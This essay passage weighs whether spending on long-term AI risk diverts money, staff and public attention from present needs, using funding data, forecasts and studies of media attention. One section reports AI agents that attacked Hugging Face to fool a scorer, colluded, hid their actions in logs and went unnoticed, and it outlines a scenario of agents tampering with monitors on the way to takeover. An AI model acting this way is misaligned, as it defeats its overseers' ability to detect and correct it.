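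For much of the 2010s, nearly half of the stockpile's budget went to anthrax vaccine. Preparing for that possible disaster left less money for respirators, which were meant for a different one. Urgent present needs, such as hungry children and crowded clinics, received little or nothing from the money saved on respirators.

COVID-19 killed about 15 million people by the end of 2021, according to the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths. The International Monetary Fund estimated the lost output at more than $12 trillion by 2024, enough to fund the commission's proposal of $4.5 billion a year for over 2,500 years. Nobody can say that the proposal would have stopped the pandemic, but if it had reduced the economic loss by only 1%, the saving would have covered its cost for about 27 years.

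Evidence about how much preparation helps is mixed. In October 2019 an index of national preparedness ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both went on to have high death rates from COVID-19. A large study in the *Lancet* in 2022 found that such scores had no meaningful connection with infection rates, while trust in government and in other people did. A 2023 analysis in *BMJ Global Health* found that better-prepared countries did have fewer deaths once it adjusted for the age of the population and for uncounted deaths. Specific preparation seems to have worked better than a high general score. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests in an emergency. It had a COVID-19 test in use by February 2020, within weeks of its first case.

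Vaccines are the best case for starting early. While studying MERS, American scientists worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs. They published the method in 2017, and two of the first COVID-19 vaccines used it. If they had waited until the new virus appeared, the vaccines would have come later or worked less well. By 2016, a team in Texas had made a SARS vaccine and wanted to test it in people, but SARS had disappeared and no one would pay for the trial. Nobody knows whether that vaccine would have helped in 2020.

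Neither the delay nor the decision to let the stockpile shrink in 2019 can be judged only by what happened next. In most years, a government could have saved the money without harm, and voters who saw full warehouses year after year might have called them a waste. But the spending already looked worthwhile in 2016, when the commission made its estimate with no pandemic in sight.

### Is AI risk still distant?

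The case for postponing work on AI risk is strongest if dangerous systems are decades away. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training of models on human feedback, had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by warning of a high risk that AI would take over within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen can stop the American army. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development continued as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip."

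A week later he put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless the industry slowed down. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. He wanted the companies to stop improving their training methods until they could protect those methods from theft, which would be an odd request if he were trying to sell more AI.

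Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. The median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as AI that can do at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job better than a strong professional, at no more than five times the cost. If it comes this century, the median expert expects it in 2050.

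| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A takeover by AI | About 10% within a year, 50% within three at full speed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | Median 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | Median 2038, with a 10% chance within three years |
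| Superforecasters | The institute's general intelligence | Median 2047, if this century |
| Experts | The same | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, if this century |

These are dates for different events, and only Christiano's is a forecast of disaster. The panel's definition is demanding, and a system might be dangerous long before it could do every office job. The institute collected the panel's answers in April and May 2026, before the summer's incidents. The median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. By 8 May one model had already reached 3.1 hours. The panel may therefore be underestimating near-term progress, though a good score on software tasks is weak evidence of when AI could run a hospital.

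Ord's best reason for expecting a longer wait is that AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. A model learning mathematics can try a problem thousands of times and have each answer checked. To learn to run a café the same way, it would first have to run 100,000 cafés at a loss. Christiano was alarmed partly by hundreds of new mathematical results. These are impressive, but they don't refute Ord's argument, because it predicts rapid progress in mathematics. Ord gave the interview on 2 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face.

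Some sceptics reject this view of AI risk entirely. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan thinks people have read too much into the incidents and that the real risks are different (interview in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann, 2026). In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker separates AI safety, which he treats as an ordinary engineering task, from "AI doom".

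*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and seldom about values. The paper used language models to pick out the arguments about AI that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, which contradicted each other in 82% of cases. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. New evidence could in principle settle much of this disagreement, but less of the dispute over how much future people matter.

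The best evidence so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but 1,200 of them made contact with each other, and about 700 of those joined the attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case of a company losing control of its AI systems so badly that they did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The attack went on for several days before anyone noticed.

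Most of the agents broke in to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but they already had a way to get those. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group, and some disguised their actions in the records. Six months earlier, researchers had seen single agents cheat by editing a test or looking up an answer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) thinks the attack is more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full takeover.

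That estimate is a personal judgement about an unprecedented path, and people could reasonably think the distance is much greater. The agents were trying to get a good score, not to gain power. They were working on hacking tasks, so their hacking is not surprising, and better isolation might have stopped them. Nothing they did shows that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down. But the incident removes one reason for thinking the danger is imaginary, because large numbers of agents cooperated for days towards an aim that nobody had given them, and the company running them did not notice.

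Cotra's scenario also weakens the argument that work on AI risk can wait for a checkpoint. Richards and colleagues expected a dangerous AI to need automated mines and factories first, which people would notice. In Cotra's scenario, which needs neither, agents hide inside an AI company, recruit each new model it builds, and tamper with the systems meant to catch them, while people keep supplying the computers and electricity. By the time governments and armies depend on those models, taking control may not require any factories. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, but doesn't predict a takeover by then. Each later step is speculative, but a funder who waits for automated mines could miss a takeover that happens this way.

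The forecasts give a rough estimate of how much value a three-year wait would lose. If a project could be ready almost at once, such as better isolation for agents under test, and would be useless after the forecast event, the share of its value lost by waiting is the chance that the event comes within three years. That chance is about half in Christiano's forecast for full-speed development and a tenth in Ord's. The expert panel's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, or roughly 5% over three years if the chance is the same every year. If a dollar does three times as much good when spent on present needs, a three-year postponement would be worthwhile only with a pass-through of more than 17 cents on Christiano's figures, 3 cents on Ord's and 2 cents on the panel's.

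Those thresholds are low, and a critic who accepts the panel's dates has a reasonable case for delaying some projects. The case is weaker for ten-year projects, because they may finish when the yearly risk is higher, and for training people whom everyone will want to hire at the same time.

Society can also delay the date. In the worked example, halving the yearly rate from 0.02 to 0.01 cuts the chance of being too late from 18% to 10%, a bigger gain than the three-year wait produced. Christiano thinks the companies would need at least several months, and perhaps a year, to secure their systems against theft. If they paused for that long, as he wants, safety researchers would gain that time without anyone diverting money from present needs.

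## What money and staff for AI risk work would otherwise do

Critics who want society to spend less on long-term AI risk rarely say whose money they would move, though the first two premises of the objection depend on it. The money may well go to malaria if a philanthropist who also buys bednets turns down an AI safety researcher, but it almost certainly won't if Google closes a safety team.

### How much money and how many people

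Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the fullest recent list of who pays for AI safety. Manifund, itself a small funder, collected figures for 13 philanthropic funders up to 1 November and warns that many of the figures are best guesses. Together, the 13 funders gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals include some double counting, because a few funders give through others, and exclude what companies and governments spend on their own safety work.

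Few people work on AI risk. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, and that 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. The true number is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out some organisations.

Spending on present AI harms is harder to count. The nearest equivalent is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year programme covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. Society spends far more than $500 million on present harms, but bank fraud teams, labour inspectors and civil-rights lawyers do much of the work, and they may not think of it as work on AI. The people working on present harms are hard to count for the same reason.

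GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) covers the global health grants of that one charity evaluator. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimates that international health aid totaled about $39 billion in 2025, a fifth less than in 2024.

| Purpose | Amount | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic AI risk, philanthropy | $570 million in 2025, $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Companies' and governments' own work |
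| Present AI harms, Humanity AI | $100 million a year on average | Every other funder |
| Global health, GiveWell's grants | $418 million in 2025, perhaps $1 billion in 2026 | Every other funder |
| Global health, all international aid | $39 billion in 2025 | Poor countries' own spending |

All but the last of these are far smaller than what the AI industry spends on construction and equipment. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta put roughly $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. That is about 700 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety. One per cent of that spending is eight times Humanity AI's five-year budget, but shareholders expect a return on the money, and only a tax or a court could send it to people whom AI has harmed.

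### Where a withheld dollar would go

The next table gives rough estimates of pass-through, meaning how many cents of each dollar withheld from AI risk work would reach the urgent need instead. The estimates are judgements based on how each funder operates, not measurements. If a dollar does three times as much good for the urgent need as for AI risk work, withholding it breaks even at a pass-through of 33 cents.

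| Funder | Cents reaching global health | Cents reaching work on present AI harms | Is the trade-off real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 65 over several years, fewer within one | About 0 | Yes, with global health |
| Donors who fund only catastrophic risks | Under 5 | Under 5 | No |
| Humanity AI's foundations | About 0 | 80, but from very few grants | Yes, on a tiny scale |
| AI companies | About 0 | 5 | No |
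| Government AI institutes | About 0 | 1 | Hardly for money, yes for staff time |
| OpenAI Foundation | 30 | 10 | Partly |
| Other new AI wealth | 10 to 30 | Under 5 | It depends on the donor |

Global health and present AI harms should be counted separately because critics often treat them as one cause. A cut to AI risk work that helps children with malaria may do nothing for someone the police arrested because of a false facial-recognition match.

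### Coefficient Giving and malaria

The objection is strongest against Coefficient Giving, the largest of the 13 funders, because it recommends grants for global health, farm animals, housing and science as well as AI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are giving away their fortune through the foundation Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and should exceed $1 billion in 2026.

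Malaria programs and AI risk work competed openly for Coefficient's money in 2023. Coefficient decided to reduce its giving to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year and to aim to double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects. Its chief executive explained the decision in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024). Coefficient's assets had fallen by half in 2022 and recovered only part of the loss. The FTX Future Fund, another large supporter of work on catastrophic risks, had collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Coefficient's staff had expected that fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually. They assume by default that returns are logarithmic, so when a field loses half its expected money, the next dollar there does about twice as much good.

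AI was only part of the reason for the reduction. Coefficient Giving attributes its stricter standard for health grants in 2023 to falling assets, a new division of its money, and better opportunities it had found elsewhere (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). GiveWell had also attracted other large donors, so its best charities needed Coefficient's money less.

The decision also delayed a health programme on lead exposure. About half of children in poorer countries have worrying levels of lead in their blood, and in March 2023 Coefficient was about to look for someone to run the programme. It waited because nobody knew how much money the health side would have once the debate over catastrophic risks ended. The programme got its own budget six months later, and Berger considers the wider delay on lead a mistake.

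But grant records don't show AI steadily taking money away from global health. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* compiled grants from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and supports both causes. Its author first concluded that AI was taking money from global health, then withdrew some of the findings when readers supplied missing data. One reader calculated from the same figures that global health grants fell by 9% between 2022 and 2024, while grants for long-term causes fell by 13%.

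In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, which gave the malaria charities far more than they had lost (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The main reason was that Coefficient expected to have much more money in future years, some of it from very volatile investments, and wanted to fill funding gaps while they were still cheap to fill. A secondary reason was that if advanced AI goes well, the world could become much richer and need less health aid, so it makes sense to spend a fixed health budget sooner. Beliefs about advanced AI, which critics blame for neglect of the poor, therefore contributed to an increase in aid for them. But Coefficient calls the increase a one-off, and the future funds may never arrive.

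Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains why the funder doesn't simply back the cause with the highest expected value. Its staff find several moral outlooks plausible, including one that puts measurable help for poor people first and one that puts preventing catastrophe first, and they doubt that a single scale can compare them. They also expect each cause to run out of excellent projects eventually. So they divide the money according to how credible they find each outlook, rather than giving any one absolute priority, and accept that this won't do the most good by any single standard. The causes still compete for money, and the funder's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds."

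If Coefficient withheld money from AI, most of it would probably go to health, even though Coefficient funds many other causes. GiveWell can choose among many health programmes of similar value, so a small change in Coefficient's standard for funding greatly changes how much Coefficient gives them. These programmes lost money when funds were short in 2023 and gained money when funds were plentiful in 2026. GiveWell also chooses the grants, so Coefficient can give more without hiring many people.

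Within a single year, less of the money would reach other causes. Coefficient's AI staff have more good projects than time to assess them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for those teams, warns that if they hire one person fewer, millions of dollars "will just sit in an account." The money will eventually be spent, because Moskovitz and Tuna intend to spend down their fortune (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*).

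Coefficient's current standard is that every $100 of health spending should buy at least a year of healthy life. If it moved $1 million out of AI and 65 cents of each dollar reached health programmes, people would gain about 6,500 healthy years. Counting only people alive now, $1 million of AI safety work saves about 80 people on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, or 3,200 years if each has 40 left, so the money should go to health instead. If the risk is instead 5% and the work is equally effective, it saves 4,000 people, or 160,000 years, which is a reason to keep the money in AI safety.

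A critic who wants more audits of hiring software would gain little from a smaller AI budget at Coefficient. None of the twelve programmes that Berger described in 2024 was for discrimination or wrongful arrest, so the money would mostly pay for more bednets and vaccines.

Some of Coefficient's AI money may still pay for bednets. When it invests in a company working on AI or biosecurity, it normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the shares could turn out to be worth much less.

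### Donors committed to one cause

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is much less flexible. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of the fund's $34 million went to AI and 7% to biological risks. If SFF rejects a proposal to study deceptive models, it will probably fund another project on catastrophic risk instead. It opened rounds for climate change and animal welfare in 2026, but they were worth only $2–4 million each.

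Humanity AI has a comparably firm commitment to addressing present harms. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the coalition's first recipients. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Another $3 million went to a project that will ask people in public libraries how their communities should use AI, and the coalition set aside $10 million for an open competition. The money came from foundations such as Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar, which would have no more to give if Tallinn stopped funding AI safety.

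Within Humanity AI, the two causes compete for money only when a member also funds safety work. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants, totalling $450,000, for international meetings of scientists on reducing risks from AI. The 2026 grant, $150,000, came from Packard's programme on democracy, rights and governance, which would probably have spent the money on something close to Humanity AI's aims. That grant equals 0.03% of what the coalition has promised.

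Critics are right that the funding is lopsided. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is 320 times as large as the coalition's grant to Gebru's institute. The gap is a good reason to ask rich people to give more to groups like hers, but it is much weaker evidence that safety funders diverted money from such groups, because most of those funders had never supported them.

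### Companies and government institutes

AI companies pay their safety teams from budgets that exist to build and sell models. If a company closed its safety team, it would probably spend the savings on computer chips, new products or more capable systems. A small share might go to the staff who block fraud and abuse on its services.

Critics should be especially wary of closing a company's safety team to free money for present harms. Many of them think faster AI development does harm, so in their view *r*, the good done by each dollar that misses the urgent need, is negative. Suppose 5 cents of each dollar saved go to present harms, where a dollar does 3 units of good, and the other 95 cents go to development, where a dollar does half a unit of harm. The gain is 0.15 units and the loss is 0.475, so closing the team makes things worse even if its work was useless. A critic who thinks company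 safety research is mainly advertising would do better to ask for fines, compensation or a tax, since a government can direct that money to the people who need it.

Government AI institutes have ordinary departmental budgets. The American centre for testing AI models is part of the Commerce Department, which shares a spending bill with NASA and the Justice Department. In principle, Congress could close the centre and give its money to the Justice Department's civil-rights lawyers. But those lawyers receive well under 1% of the money in the bill, so they would get less than a cent of each dollar saved if Congress spread the savings proportionally.

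The British case is different. The government set up its AI body in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. They also gave it a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse images, so it did not abandon present harms altogether. Tests for weapons and tests for racial bias compete for its experts' time, but ministers decide which come first, and they could reverse the decision on bias without moving any money.

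In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger told Smith (2026) that these institutes also struggle to keep their staff. He thinks philanthropy can pay for expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators might later hire the people trained with that money.

### New AI fortunes

A great deal of money has no settled purpose yet. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Smith reports that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation gives. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

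For a donor who hasn't chosen a cause, AI safety competes with every other cause, but the most likely alternative to a grant this year may be keeping the shares. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modeled how much of the new wealth could reach AI safety, given how easily donors can sell their shares, how quickly they give and which causes they prefer. The same factors would also reduce what reached a malaria charity. If 5% of $40 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, more than all 13 funders expect to give in 2026, and $38 billion would remain for other causes.

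The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large part of OpenAI, has already chosen to fund medical research, "AI resilience" and civil society. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million for AI safety in 2026. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published the list. Money cut from AI resilience could well go to medicine, so the trade-off inside the foundation is partly real. But research into future cures is often frontier work too, and the resilience programme already addresses a present concern, AI's effect on young people.

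### Engineers in the 1960s

Skilled people are harder to move than money, and by 1963 scientists had begun to complain of Apollo's "distorting demands on skilled manpower," according to the NASA history *Moonport*. Another NASA history, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, says opposition to the crewed programme peaked that spring and summer, after the agency asked Congress to raise its budget by 54%. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, told a Senate committee that diverting talent into space was damaging nearly every field of science, technology and medicine.

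*Personnel Growth*, an appendix on the staff who ran NASA's crewed flights, counts 354 scientists and engineers in June 1961 and 1,514 two years later. NASA's contractors hired many more, and Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak. These numbers show that the programme was large, but not what its engineers would have done without it. The government went ahead anyway, and Apollo was still its first priority in space at the end of 1963.

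NASA and the armed forces cut their orders a few years later, which was a rough test of Abelson's argument. Many engineers lost their jobs, though his argument would suggest that other fields were waiting for them. By 1971 about 3% of American engineers were unemployed, a high rate for the profession, and the Nixon administration was paying to retrain them. An engineer who knew how to guide a rocket was of limited use to a city housing department, and the department often had no money to hire one.

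### When more money raises pay

A research programme can also take talent from another in a less visible way, by bidding up scientists' pay. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists hardly changes in the short run, so a government that suddenly wants more research has to compete for the same people. The economist Austan Goolsbee tested this in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), using wage data from the Current Population Survey, a regular government survey of American households. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

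He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Of the $130 to $150 of additional research that an estimate credits to a programme, only about $100 is research, and the rest is higher pay for work that scientists would have done anyway. Private firms, including those with no government contracts, also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research of their own.

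This gives Abelson's complaint some support, because a programme can hurt other fields without reducing their budgets. It is weaker evidence about the long run, when higher pay attracts students into a profession.

AI safety looks like a field where this could happen. If the number of staff keeps growing by about 40% a year, as it did from 2022 to 2025, it will reach about 1,540 in 2026. Philanthropic money per person would then rise from about $520,000 to $1.2 million. Much of the increase will pay for computing or cover several years at once, and the staff count includes people philanthropists don't pay. But some of the increase will go into salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay more to compete for talented people.

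Those higher salaries might hurt groups that work on present harms. An organisation with a $500,000 grant to test commercial software for bias can hire four engineers for a year at $125,000 each, but only two and a half at $200,000. But safety charities are not the main cause of high pay. In his 2025 letter, Berger says that some of the people Coefficient wants to hire could earn millions a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and that Coefficient won't match that. Even if every safety charity closed, the companies would still compete for the same engineers.

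### Would safety researchers work on present harms?

The best evidence of what staff would otherwise do would be a survey asking safety researchers what they would do if their field had no money. The available career data mostly show where people ended up. MATS, a training programme that began as a student project and received its first $250,000 from Coefficient in 2019, reports that more than 80% of its former fellows now work full-time on AI safety and security. That suggests the training leads to the intended jobs, but it doesn't show which jobs the fellows would otherwise have taken.

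For most of the 600 technical researchers, the most likely other job is probably building AI products. Coefficient originally supported MATS to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety, and people with that background have well-paid alternatives in industry. The 500 people in non-technical work include policy specialists, who could more easily move to privacy, employment law or consumer protection.

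Some people who work on AI risk would otherwise be working for the poor. Berger spent most of his career at Coefficient on global health and was at first sceptical of its AI work, but he now runs an organisation that commits more than $1 billion a year to AI safety. People also move the other way. The OpenAI Foundation hired one of his colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on disease.

Suppose, as a rough guess, that one in twenty of the 600 technical staff and one in four of the 500 others would otherwise work on present AI harms. That makes 30 plus 125, or 155 people, about 14% of the field. Gaining 155 experienced people would help a small group of charities a great deal. But getting them this way would mean losing the work of all 1,100, and somebody would still have to pay the 155 in their new jobs.

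It may be easier to recruit from the applicants MATS turns away, since it accepts only 4% to 7%. Some of them will lack the right skills, but others are capable people who want to make AI less harmful and have not found a job doing it. A group that tests hiring software could employ them without taking anyone from AI safety, if it had the money.

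## Does concern about future AI risk draw attention from present harms?

Most critics who raise the present-first objection are talking about attention, so charities' accounts can't show whether they are right. Newspaper space, legislators' time and readers' capacity to worry are all limited, but in different ways, so talk of extinction could crowd out present harms in one of them and not in another.

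### Why one worry might displace another, or feed it

An editor who adds a story to a half-hour news broadcast must drop or shorten another. A legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings before the session ends. Feelings are less obviously limited in this way. In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry," so that concern about the environment falls when another concern rises. Researchers later used the idea to explain why people seemed to care less about climate change after the 2008 recession.

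Worry about future AI risk might also make people more worried about present harms. Someone who reads that AI could escape human control may become more suspicious of the AI that screens job applications, especially if the same companies make both.

Attention to a risk and worry about it can also change separately, at least for a while. But CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening. Risks they weren't attending to seemed less dangerous. So extinction stories could eventually reduce concern about wrongful arrests just by taking the space in which readers would have learned about the arrests.

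### Disasters that missed the news

The best evidence that some news stories crowd out others comes from foreign disasters. In May 1999, a storm in India killed a reported 278 people the same day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims received no relief from the American government. A year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. The American ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, and relief followed.

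In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether this was typical, using about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They measured how many minutes each evening's broadcasts gave to their top three stories. A sensational trial in Los Angeles can raise that number, but it doesn't affect how badly flood victims in Bangladesh need help. If relief falls when the number is high, it is probably because the news didn't cover the flood.

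According to results quoted in *Natural disasters and news media bias* (2017), an extra 2.4 minutes spent on the top news stories lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by four percentage points and its chance of relief by three. These effects are large, because the networks covered only about 10% of disasters and the government sent relief to about 20%.

This supports the critics, because officials changed their actions, not only their opinions. But the same figures suggest that little of the extra time for top stories came from disaster coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg usually averaged the time given to top stories over the 40 days after a disaster, so 2.4 extra minutes a day comes to 96 minutes on each network. About 16 disasters happen in 40 days, and a drop of four percentage points in each one's chance of coverage means that, on average, fewer than one lost its coverage. Most of the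 96 minutes must therefore have come from other stories. An editor who drops a story about extinction could likewise replace it with an election or a football match rather than a story about present harms.

### Climate change during the pandemic

COVID-19 was an unusually good test of the finite pool of worry, because an enormous new worry arrived within weeks. Attention to climate change clearly fell. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook and found that sharing of climate content dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020, then recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires.

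Concern about climate change held up much better. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to the respondent's own family, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger future threat to the world, and 33% chose COVID-19. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half.

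School strikes and the Australian wildfires also took place in the 14 months between the surveys, and they might have raised concern enough to hide a decline. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because people who had heard of those events changed their views no more than people who had not.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An early summary of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), drew on some 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change. The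 researchers concluded that "worry begets worry," though a month of general anxiety could have raised both.

Some researchers interpret the pandemic differently. The abstract of another Twitter study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), reports that climate tweets contained less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases rose, and presents this as support for Weber's idea. But the tone of tweets depends on who is tweeting as well as how each person feels. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence as mixed.

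Another result from Sisco and colleagues may matter more for AI. When attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to unemployment and the economy rose with it, while attention to climate change and terrorism fell. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so a story about one led naturally to the other. Extinction risk and biased hiring software fall between these two cases, because they involve the same technology and often the same companies, but one does not cause the other.

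### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' claim on AI itself in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

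The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and their opening lines presenting AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

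Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be if it happened. The second experiment introduced the questions about likelihood and impact because the researchers realised that "capable" might mix the two together. The third experiment asked all three questions. The table shows the difference between people who had read the extinction headlines and people who had read nothing.

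| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| The same | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| The same | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
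| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*P* is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. With 69 registered hypotheses, about three would fall below that by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the *P* values upwards.

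The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and six of the seven estimates for those harms went up. Participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not repeat it, and the unadjusted *P* value there implies that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.16 points out of ten, which could easily be chance. These results are compatible with a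 small effect on how serious present harms seem, but hard to reconcile with a large one.

The experiments have other limits. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from reading about extinction every day for a month. They were compared with people who had read nothing, whereas an extinction story in a real newspaper takes space from another story, perhaps a report on wrongful arrests. Participants could also rate every harm as serious without giving anything up.

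People may behave differently when they have to choose between causes. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which information about the importance of charity increased donations to charities and reduced donations to politics. Information about the importance of political campaigns had the opposite effect. Records from the American Red Cross and the Federal Election Commission showed a similar pattern, in which foreign disasters drew money away from politics. Reading about extinction might therefore change where people donate, even if it doesn't change their opinion of biased software.

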